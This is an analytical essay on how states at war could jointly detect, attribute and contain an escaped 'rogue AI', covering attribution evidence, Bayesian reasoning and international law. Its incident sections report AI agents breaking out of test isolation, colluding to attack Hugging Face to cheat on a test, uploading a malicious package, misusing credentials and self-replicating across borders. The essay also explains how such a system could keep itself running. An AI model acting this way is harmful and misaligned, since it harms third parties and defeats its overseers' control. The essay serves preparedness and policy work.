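# How States at War Could Jointly Contain a Rogue AI

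## What a rogue AI is and why stopping one may need an enemy's help

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or state and keeps running despite efforts to stop it. Nobody has confirmed a case, but researchers plan for one because AI systems can now work for many hours without supervision, break into computers and copy software from one machine to another. A rogue AI with copies in several countries could be beyond the reach of any one government. Several governments would then have to contain it together, which means stopping it from spreading or acting, even if some copies remain. Some of those governments might be at war with each other.

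No two states have tried to contain a rogue AI together, in war or in peace. The closest experience comes from nuclear accidents, epidemics, terrorism and malware (software that damages or takes over computers).

### Loss of control and rogue AI

The wider term is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Definitions vary widely. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) apply the term when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. They also found that the AI industry's safety frameworks set no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response to such an incident.

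Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to rate loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, better known as the "Loss of Control Playbook" of the AI safety group Apollo Research. They found 40 scenarios in 130 works and rated the 12 that were concrete enough. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI from doing more and halting the damage already under way.

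Loss of control therefore has three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage but people can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure that Stix and colleagues took from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.

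Joint containment applies to the middle degree, because a government can deal with a deviation by itself and an extinction would leave nobody to cooperate. But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show an AI that has done little damage yet and is already very hard to remove. This case may matter most between enemies, since early action takes the least effort and the evidence to justify it is thinnest.

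The term "rogue AI" is also narrower than "loss of control." *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental cases from adversarial ones. In an accidental case, many automated systems might interact faster than people can supervise them, and disconnecting them from each other ends the problem. Rogue AI cases are adversarial, meaning the AI works against the response and adapts to it.

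The words "any person or state" matter a great deal in wartime. Suppose an army uses an AI to attack the enemy's computers. The victims cannot control the AI, but the army can call it off, so it is a weapon and not a rogue AI. If the army loses that ability, the AI becomes rogue, though the victims may see no difference in what it does to their machines.

### What an AI needs to keep running

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure an AI would need to operate at global scale: data centers, networks, power, factories and robots. A system that only has to survive as software needs less: its model weights, some compute (chips and the data centers that house them), electricity, usually a network connection, and either money or stolen machines.

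The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and whoever has them can run the model. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, the weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, come to about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett adds that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. A government that watches only the large training sites would miss most of the places where a copy could run.

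A copy needs network access to spread, earn money and communicate, but if its weights are on the machine it runs on, it can keep computing after the machine is disconnected from the network. Cutting the power stops it, but only while the power stays off.

A rogue AI that rents compute needs money to pay for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that earns enough to cover its own computing, storage and transaction fees. Cryptocurrency would help such an agent because controlling the funds requires a cryptographic key, not a verified human identity. Identity checks at cloud companies are still an obstacle. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that models could not reliably pass them, although its estimates of what AI agents can do have quickly become outdated.

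A rogue AI that steals compute doesn't have to pay for it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave a model one instruction on a machine in Canada. With no further human help, it broke into a machine in the United States and installed a working copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each machine had a single specialised chip. The conditions were easy, because the researchers had told the model to replicate, built a known kind of weakness into each target and left the targets undefended. Even so, in the main series of tests the same model completed one such step in only a third of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how far an AI would get against defended networks.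 It does show that national borders don't make replication harder, and that somebody has to disable every copy.

A partial shutdown, such as one by a single country, mainly delays a rogue AI whose copies can still find new machines. Suppose a third of the copies run in each of three countries, and one country removes every copy on its territory. The remaining copies would replace the loss in about six-tenths of the time their number takes to double. Even a shutdown that removed nine in ten copies would set the AI back only a little more than three doublings. These figures are a worst case, because real growth would slow as vulnerable machines ran out and defenders responded.

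The difficulty of shutdown depends as much on where the copies run as on how many there are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown technically relatively straightforward while an AI is confined to data centers. Once it has spread widely over personal computers, shutdown may not be feasible. A developer needs no foreign help if the weights have never left its servers, because it can switch those servers off however many foreign systems the model has reached.

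### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI was in that position in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models, during tests of their hacking ability, got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents (separate running instances) had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attacking agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test.

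Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, after a security alert, and realised on July 20 that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then, The Decoder reported. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible. Attribution, the work of establishing who or what caused an attack, therefore took nine days, even though the two companies were at peace and one of them held the agents' complete records.

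The disclosure led the AI company Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, reported that the company's Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in an alignment assessment of all four. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

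Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to an operational failure. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. In each run, it found only one instance at work, no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusion. Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number, failed, and then got what it needed through a free email service, which suggests that lack of funds slows such a system but doesn't necessarily stop it.

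Similar incidents have happened outside these two companies' test setups. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. A model can therefore act without permission even when it hasn't broken out of a sealed test environment. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a US security firm as saying that Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment. In a future war, either side's AI could escape.

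None of these was a self-sustaining rogue AI. The models were working on tests that people had set, and they did not create copies that bought or stole their own compute and kept running after the test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. More than half a year ago, METR judged that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

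### Two states at war and a neutral third

Suppose States A and B are at war and State C is neutral. A company in A has trained an AI, and copies of it have escaped. Some run on rented machines in A, some on hijacked servers in B, and some in C's commercial data centers, which have customers on both sides.

A can shut down the copies on its own territory, but the others will keep running. It can ask C for help, and C may well agree. To stop the copies in B, A can either persuade B to act or attack, by breaking into B's computers or bombing the buildings that house them. Either attack would be an act of war, and B will treat it as one. Gruetzemacher describes the same choice between coordination and violating other countries' sovereignty, but leaves the geopolitics aside. Force might work against one known building, but it works badly against copies that only B can locate.

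War also removes most of what made the 2026 incidents manageable. OpenAI notified Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection, and let outside investigators work on its premises. A and B have probably closed their embassies, so they have no routine way to deliver a message or judge how the other side has taken it. Engineers who used to exchange warnings about malware have lost touch, or their governments forbid them to talk. The two states no longer trust each other, and some of that distrust is reasonable. Barnett argues that it could be infeasible to prove to other states that every copy of a model is gone, even when it is, so B has grounds to suspect that A has kept one as a weapon. Neither state has spare capacity, because the people who could hunt for the copies are defending military networks and the data centers that ought to close are serving the war.

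Gruetzemacher's sequence for handling an incident runs from detection and verification through containment and neutralisation to recovery. War inserts four more tasks before containment, which gives the following order:

1. Recognise the threat. Someone has to notice the copies and establish that no person or state is directing them. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, built a crisis exercise around a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.
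2. Decide to disclose it. A would have to admit, in the middle of a war, that one of its own companies lost the system.
3. Reach the enemy. An incident channel is an agreed line by which one government warns another of a serious AI incident; the United States and China have agreed on one, as Thorbecke notes, but A and B need a line that still works after the shooting starts, or a neutral state to carry messages.
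4. Share evidence. B needs indicators of compromise, the technical traces (addresses, file fingerprints) that show which machines the AI has taken over. Handing them over may also show B how much A can see inside its networks.
5. Keep countermeasures from looking like attacks. This is deconfliction: arrangements that stop rival forces from hitting each other by accident, without making them allies.
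6. Cut networks and shut down data centers, in A, B and C at close to the same time, since any country that waits gives the copies somewhere to go.
7. Remove the copies and check that the others have done so. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI may have left dormant copies on scattered devices.
8. Restart. Reconnecting before the copies are gone puts everyone back where they started, and the side that reconnects first has a military advantage for as long as the other stays dark.

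## Telling a rogue AI from an enemy attack

State B, at war with State A, finds AI agents inside the control systems of its power stations. A has been attacking B's computers for months, so B suspects A. If B is right, it has to defend itself and perhaps hit back. If the agents are escaped copies that nobody controls, B needs A's help, and a counterattack would waste time while the copies are still few. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise gave American officials and analysts a peacetime version of this problem.

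### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the US president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser who had called them together. The groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group was a current or former official, compared with only one of the 12 players in the third.

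In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. An intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world but doesn't identify the attacker. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems worldwide, and have begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

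All four groups spent part of the first turn on who was behind the attack and whether China was involved, because their advice depended on the answer. Players considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

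They then looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be right whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But a state at war might well regret isolating its data centers, because some of them serve the front, and losing them would help the enemy if it was behind the attack.

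The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of whether they could find out. The players never had to work out whether the attack came from a rogue AI or an enemy, because a briefer told them at the start of the second turn. The groups were small, and the researchers drew common themes from notes and changed the scenario slightly between runs. All the players were advising an American president, and without anyone playing China, the exercise couldn't test how they would respond if China denied the attack, lied about it or offered to help.

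The two countries in the scenario were also at peace. A war would make each side far more suspicious, but it would also change the players' dilemma. A and B would already have mobilised, so B could ask A for help without giving up a chance to deter war. They could in principle keep fighting over territory while shutting down the same networks.

### Evidence that could separate the two causes

Players in the exercise wanted a reliable way to trace AI agents to their origin or owner, and a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Knowing whose AI it is does not show whether anyone ordered the attack, and B would lack access to much of the evidence on both questions.

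Damage to both sides is the most obvious sign of a rogue AI, since a weapon should mostly spare the state that launched it. But each state knows only its own losses, and in wartime it hides them because the enemy could use a list of failed power stations to choose its next targets. Damage to both sides could also come from an enemy attack, since malware can spread to its maker's systems and a careful attacker could sacrifice a few of its own machines as cover. Damage that seriously hurts the suspected attacker's war effort would be much harder to explain in either of these ways.

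Victims have a harder time seeing that an attack has no military purpose. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, which has no military use, but Hugging Face could not tell this at the time. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI came forward, describes an intruder that stole credentials, moved from one group of servers to another over a weekend and mixed decoys in with its real activity. An intelligence service preparing a later attack would do much the same.

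OpenAI's records of the test and of the models' written reasoning showed the purpose. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, identifies a common pattern in which a model pursued its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. Such written reasoning is valuable because it may mention any orders the model received, although models do not always write down what drives them. Whoever runs the machine holds this reasoning, so if the agents are running on hijacked servers in B, B may already have the evidence that would clear A.

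Unexplained use of compute is another clue. Most automated hacking tools have needed little computation, as *Tipping the Scales* (2025) notes, whereas the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly need a lot. A large group of capable agents should therefore leave a trail in data centers, such as chips busy with work that no customer ordered. Data center owners would see it first, and many of them may be in neutral State C. RAND's players expected the US government to depend on network owners in the same way. But heavy compute use shows only that capable AI is at work, since A's army could rent or hijack the same chips. A rogue AI is more likely if the agents are taking compute that A's army needs. A single copy of an AI on a small cluster might leave no noticeable trail.

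The model's origin may also be unclear. Hugging Face worked out that a system of autonomous agents was behind the intrusion and that it seemed to be built on a software framework for security research. It could not tell which model was driving the agents, or whether that model was hosted by a company or available for anyone to download. Identifying the model would not have settled who was responsible, because an open model from A could be used by A's army, a criminal or someone in B.

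The developer can best recognise its own model, by comparing the traces with its logs, but only if it knows to look. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that security experts were surprised that AI companies lacked the internal controls to notice escapes as they happened. A's government could therefore deny in good faith that the AI came from A, then discover a week later that it did. B would probably take the correction as proof that A had lied.

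AI speeds up part of this work. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, when this would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so it had to switch to an open model on its own servers. A government that wants this kind of analysis in a crisis should choose and test such a model beforehand. But the analysis did not reveal who owned the attacking AI. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that the hacking ended on July 13, a week before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

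### How much evidence a state at war would need

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how B's starting assumption affects the time it needs. Let $R$ mean that a rogue AI is responsible, $M$ that A's military is, and $E$ a piece of evidence. Leaving out terrorists and other states for simplicity, the rule is

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid M)}$$

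The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the evidence came in. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a rogue AI is responsible than if A is.

Suppose B starts with a 5% probability that the AI is rogue, or odds of 1 to 19. B then learns that the same agents have wrecked servers that A's army relies on, which is ten times as likely if the AI is rogue. The odds become 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. Next, a cloud company in C reports that the agents have been renting chips with money stolen from both sides. If that is also ten times as likely with a rogue AI, and independent of the first piece of evidence, the odds become 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%.

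War should lower the prior probability of a rogue AI because enemy attacks become more frequent. Suppose the 5% is the share of serious AI intrusions in peacetime that come from escaped AIs, with the rest coming from A. If A now attacks ten times as often while escapes stay as rare as before, the prior odds of an escape fall to 1 to 190, or a probability of about 0.5%.

| Independent items of evidence, each ten times likelier with a rogue AI | Probability of a rogue AI, peacetime prior | Probability of a rogue AI, wartime prior |
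|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.5% |
| One | 34% | 5% |
| Two | 84% | 34% |
| Three | 98% | 84% |

At war, B needs one more piece of evidence of the same strength to be as sure as it would be in peacetime. If each piece takes three days to find and the AI's copies double every day, B will face eight times as many copies by the time it reaches the same conclusion. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the prior for an event that has never happened.

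War can also weaken the evidence, because both armies may be using hastily tested AI weapons that hit strange targets or damage their own side. If each piece of evidence were only five times as likely with a rogue AI as without one, B would still be just 77% confident after four pieces that it faced a rogue AI.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, meaning that once we know who is responsible, one item doesn't make another more likely. Suppose B's second item is an ally's report that relies on the same server logs as the first. The report adds nothing, so the probability stays at 34%. If the overlap is only partial and the report has a likelihood ratio of two, the probability rises to 51%. In either case, an official who counts the report as independent evidence will put the probability at 84%.

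The US military nearly acted on a mistake of this kind in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Feng (2026) relays CNN's account in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about a Chinese ship's cargo, then used AI to write a report, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review uncovered the error. A reader could easily have thought that the public information and the intercepts independently supported the report's conclusion, although the chatbot had processed both.

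A rogue AI might deliberately plant traces on several machines that all point to state A, and investigators in state B could count each one as separate evidence against A. The attackers who targeted Hugging Face left decoys, though these did not lead to a war.

B can act before it is nearly certain, however. Suppose that fighting A over a rogue AI's attack would harm B four times as much as cooperating with A over an attack that A had ordered. If $p$ is the probability of a rogue AI, the expected harm is $4p$ from fighting and $1-p$ from cooperating, so cooperating is better once $p$ exceeds 20%. B passes that threshold after one item of evidence with the peacetime prior and after two with the wartime prior. B loses far less by asking A a question than by joining A in shutting down networks, so it should be willing to ask at a much lower probability. B could also combine smaller versions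 of the responses that RAND's players considered, since these exclude each other only at full scale.

### When a state blames its own attack on a runaway AI

B can also make the opposite mistake and cooperate with A in response to an attack that A ordered. By falsely claiming that an AI acted alone, A might avoid retaliation and perhaps legal responsibility, and it might persuade B to disconnect its networks just before A launches an offensive.

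A's claim that it lost control of an AI is weak evidence by itself, because A might also say this if it had attacked. Suppose A would certainly admit to losing an AI if it had lost one, and would tell the same story half the time if it had attacked. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of two, so if B initially put the probability of a rogue AI at 5%, it rises to only about 10%. Suppose A also gives B what it needs to find and disable the agents. An honest A might do so 80% of the time and a guilty A only 4% of the time, since it would be disabling its own weapon. This help has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability to about 68%. B should ask for help that an attacker would be unlikely to give, although an honest government may also hesitate to share technical evidence with an enemy.

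B can also watch what the agents do. If they avoid A's army, hit targets that suit A's next offensive, or stop when A wins a concession, somebody is probably steering them. A real runaway would keep harming A however the war went. This test takes time, and A could fake some of the harm, but faking it for weeks would take a lot of resources.

A state's admission also deserves less credit if it comes only once its enemy has proof. OpenAI, by contrast, came forward while Hugging Face still didn't know who was responsible.

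OpenAI also let outside researchers check its account. B would not trust investigators chosen by A, but it might accept investigators from State C. They would still depend on records supplied by A, and an army that had planned its excuse in advance could have faked those records too. Traces on machines in B and C are harder for A to forge, so B should give them more weight.

An honest account may not match the victim's evidence at first. OpenAI initially said that its models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Hugging Face had traced the break-in to a malicious dataset. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes the two accounts as materially different. Yet Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that his company strongly believed there had been no malicious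 intent. Governments at war would be much less forgiving, and B could easily reject an honest account because of an early mistake in it.

The excuse may also be partly true. An article in The National Interest (2026) objects to describing break-outs as things that simply happen to AI companies. In the OpenAI case, people had lowered the model's safety limits, designed the test environment and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. Similarly, A's army might launch an AI at B on purpose and then lose control of it. B would need A's help even though A had started the attack. Containment depends more on whether A can still stop the agents than on who launched them. B can ask A to prove its control by stopping them, but B would learn little from a refusal, because A might be unable to stop them or might only be pretending that it can't.

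### Minutes to decide

Collecting and testing all this evidence takes days, which leaders may not have. In September 2026, experts from a US–China dialogue on AI and national security warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, reported the warning and the accompanying proposals. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of China's Fudan University wrote the proposals. Both had taken part in the dialogue, which Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019.

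A leader with only minutes to decide who is behind an attack has to rely almost entirely on who seemed most likely beforehand, which in wartime is the enemy. Automated systems may shorten the time further. Jiang described how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

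Some proposals would limit what AI may do without a human order. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and adding protections for energy, finance and health care. He also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the term for different degrees of autonomy.

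Such rules would make an attack easier to interpret. If A let its military AI choose targets freely, an attack on B's nuclear command could be deliberate, accidental or something in between. Under Sisson's rule, an attack would mean that either a person in A ordered it or A had lost control of the system. But B would have to believe that A was following the rule, and it would have little reason to believe that during a war.

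Jiang also proposed a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Within minutes of the operation, "still under investigation" may be the only honest answer. That answer would give B a reason to wait, if waiting were not too dangerous, though it would not prove A's innocence.

Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Baptista and Chen reported them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that President Trump and President Xi ended their Washington summit a week later without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began. Such a line is useful only if someone answers it, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the Chinese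 balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Freeman thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer.

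## What the law allows and requires between enemies

An incident line would let A warn B about an escaped AI, but no treaty in force requires A to do so. General international law may require a warning, although governments disagree about how it applies to computers. A's own laws may make sending a warning a crime.

### Whether A must warn B

The nuclear accident conventions and the World Health Organization's health regulations require governments to report some radiation leaks and diseases that cross borders, but a rogue AI is neither. The Council of Europe (2024) opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature. The treaty excludes national defence and lets governments leave out activities that protect their national security. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and in late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed only one, from the European Union.

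The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is probably not a treaty. Each government announced it in its own words. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised a channel for "SI incidents" ("super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI), while China's State Council promised one for "AI incidents". Neither announcement requires a government to send a warning. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send one promptly, not that it must.

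The best precedent in general international law is the Corfu Channel case. In 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships, whoever had laid them. The judges relied partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. By analogy, if A knows that copies of the AI on its territory are attacking B, the fact that nobody in A ordered the attack doesn't excuse A's silence. But Albania and Britain were at peace, and the court considered the demands of humanity stricter in peace than in war.

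A Hague convention of 1907 requires a state at war that can no longer monitor its contact mines to announce the danger zones to shipowners and governments "as soon as military exigencies permit". States have therefore accepted, at least once, a duty to warn of a weapon they no longer control. The rule covers only sea mines, and if a rule for AI had a similar exception, A could delay a warning for as long as its generals wanted.

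Governments disagree about whether the Corfu Channel duty applies in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan treat it as binding there. The United States, Britain and Israel doubt that enough states have acted on it to make it law, and UN members have jointly endorsed only a voluntary version. Coco and Dias's *Handle with Care* examines what such duties, known as due diligence, require of states that use AI. Even if the duty is binding in cyberspace, a state only has to take reasonable steps against the harm, so A could comply by quietly shutting down the copies. A would have to warn B only if it couldn't stop the copies alone. The duty also depends on where the copies are, so once the last one has left A, the duty falls mainly on B and C.

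The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, adopted a stricter but nonbinding rule in 2001, in its articles on hazardous activities that could harm other countries. In an emergency, the state where the activity takes place should notify the states at risk without delay. The articles cover only harm through physical consequences, so they might apply to an AI that opens the gates of a dam but probably not to one that copies itself from server to server.

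*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a duty from the right to life instead. Governments must protect people from natural disasters, which nobody causes, so they should also have to protect people from an AI that nobody controls. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for serious environmental damage that its activities cause abroad, and the article extends this to AI. The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious, so B's citizens would have a weak case there. In 2024 it refused to hear young Portuguese applicants' climate claims against 32 countries other than their own, and in 2021 it declined jurisdiction over the active fighting in the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia.

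It seems to me that, as a matter of law, war narrows the general duty between enemies rather than replacing it with the laws of war. A may lawfully attack B's military computers on purpose, so it would be strange if A had to warn B about an AI that hits the same machines by accident. On this reading, A need not protect targets that it may lawfully attack, but it still has to act when the AI threatens hospitals or other civilian systems.

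 A also owes the full peacetime duty to neutral C, and a warning to C might well reach B.

### Which of the AI's acts count as A's

According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), if A's army fielded the AI, A is responsible for the AI's conduct, regardless of who or what carried out each action. Losing control of the AI would not obviously change this, since a state is also responsible for soldiers who disobey orders. The counterargument is that an AI is not a soldier, so A is responsible for launching a system it couldn't control, but not for each action the system took afterwards.

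If a private company lost control of the AI, A is responsible for the company's acts only if A directed or controlled them. The International Court of Justice applied this test strictly in the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, holding that financing and equipping rebels, and even selecting their targets, was not enough. A might still be responsible for its own failure to prevent the harm. Because A would bear less responsibility for a company's accident than for its army's, B has reason to doubt A when it blames a company.

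### Which treaties survive the outbreak of war

The 1969 Vienna Convention, the main treaty about treaties, left open how war affects them (Caflisch, *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*). The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2011) start from the rule that war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, whether between enemies or between a warring state and a neutral. Whether a treaty survives depends on its subject, purpose and number of parties, and on the scale and length of the war. An annex lists twelve types of treaty that are likely to continue at least in part, including those on human rights, the environment and diplomatic relations, and those that set up international organisations. Iraq and Iran, for example, sat next to each other in UN bodies while they were at war.

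A two-country agreement on AI incidents fits none of the twelve types neatly. Its parties could avoid the problem by including a clause that says the agreement applies during war, because the draft articles give effect to such a clause. Enemies that had not done this could still conclude a new treaty while fighting.

The articles leave a large loophole for self-defence. A state defending itself may suspend a treaty to the extent that it is incompatible with that defence, and B could argue that handing over server logs would expose its military networks. An aggressor may not suspend a treaty if it would benefit from doing so, but in most wars each side calls the other the aggressor. The articles do not release states from duties that exist independently of any treaty, but they are only a draft that the UN General Assembly has noted.

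### Cutting telecommunications and asking for data

The constitution of the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, would probably remain in force during a war because it founds an international organisation. It gives governments wide freedom to cut off communications. Article 34 lets a state cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security. Article 35 lets it suspend international service altogether, or only with certain countries or for certain kinds of traffic, as long as it immediately notifies every other member through the ITU's secretary-general.

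A could therefore lawfully isolate its own networks, but would have to tell B that it had done so. This is the closest thing to an existing treaty duty to inform the enemy, though A does not have to explain why it disconnected. Neither article requires B to disconnect as well, or allows A to cut links inside B.

The UN cybercrime convention would add a way to ask for data. Article 41, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires each party to have a contact point available around the clock. Contact points could give technical advice, help preserve data and supply data "to avert an emergency". Data preserved at another state's request would be kept for at least 60 days while that state prepared a formal request to see it.

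The network is for criminal investigations, so it is poorly suited to a rogue AI. As long as B suspects human hackers, it can open a criminal case and ask for help. Proof that no person was behind the intrusion could undermine that case just when B most needed the data. A party may also refuse formal legal assistance that is likely to harm its sovereignty or security, and a state at war could claim such harm from almost any enemy request, but it would first have to consult the other side and give reasons.

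The UN Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on December 4 but only three ratifications. The Dutch government's treaty database lists these as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all of which have opted out of the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. Meduza reports in *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* that Russia plans to ratify with reservations.

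In several current rivalries, also, only one side has signed the convention. Russia, China and Iran have signed, but the United States has not, and neither Ukraine nor Israel had by late September. The United States, Ukraine and Israel belong to the older Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has its own round-the-clock network, but Russia, China and Iran have never joined it.

### Domestic laws against helping the enemy

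An engineer who sends B a list of infected machines may break several laws at home, even if international law favours sending it. The United States has typical examples:

| Type of law | US example | What might break it | Who can permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Espionage Act (1917) | Giving the enemy classified logs | The agency that classified them |
| Sanctions | Orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Providing software or technical help to a sanctioned government | Treasury Department |
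| Export control | Export Administration Regulations | Sending controlled tools or technical data abroad | Commerce Department |
| Trading with the enemy | Trading with the Enemy Act (1917) | Doing business with the enemy, or sending it almost any message | The president |

The last of these has the broadest wording, but its wartime bans apply only if Congress has declared war, which it last did in 1942. Sanctions are the more likely obstacle today. A treason charge would be hard to prove, because the US Supreme Court held in 1945 that helping an enemy is not treason without an intent to betray. But an engineer who deletes a copy of the AI from somebody else's server may be guilty of hacking.

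In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, exempted technical exchanges for responding to cyber incidents from its restrictions on intrusion technology. The exemption does not lift sanctions or secrecy rules.

A government could lift its sanctions for this purpose with a general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for. In 2022 the US Treasury used one to expand the communications software and services that companies could offer to Iranians. A licence for AI emergencies could name the teams allowed to contact the enemy, limit them to sharing indicators of compromise and removal instructions, and require them to copy every message to their own government. Few engineers would risk prison with only a verbal assurance, so officials would have to prepare the matching secrecy and export permissions at the same time, preferably before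 a war.

### Acting against copies in B or C

If B or C consents, A may disable copies on its territory within the limits the two states agree on. Between enemies, the consent should specify the machines, the method and the hours, so that B can tell the agreed operation from an attack.

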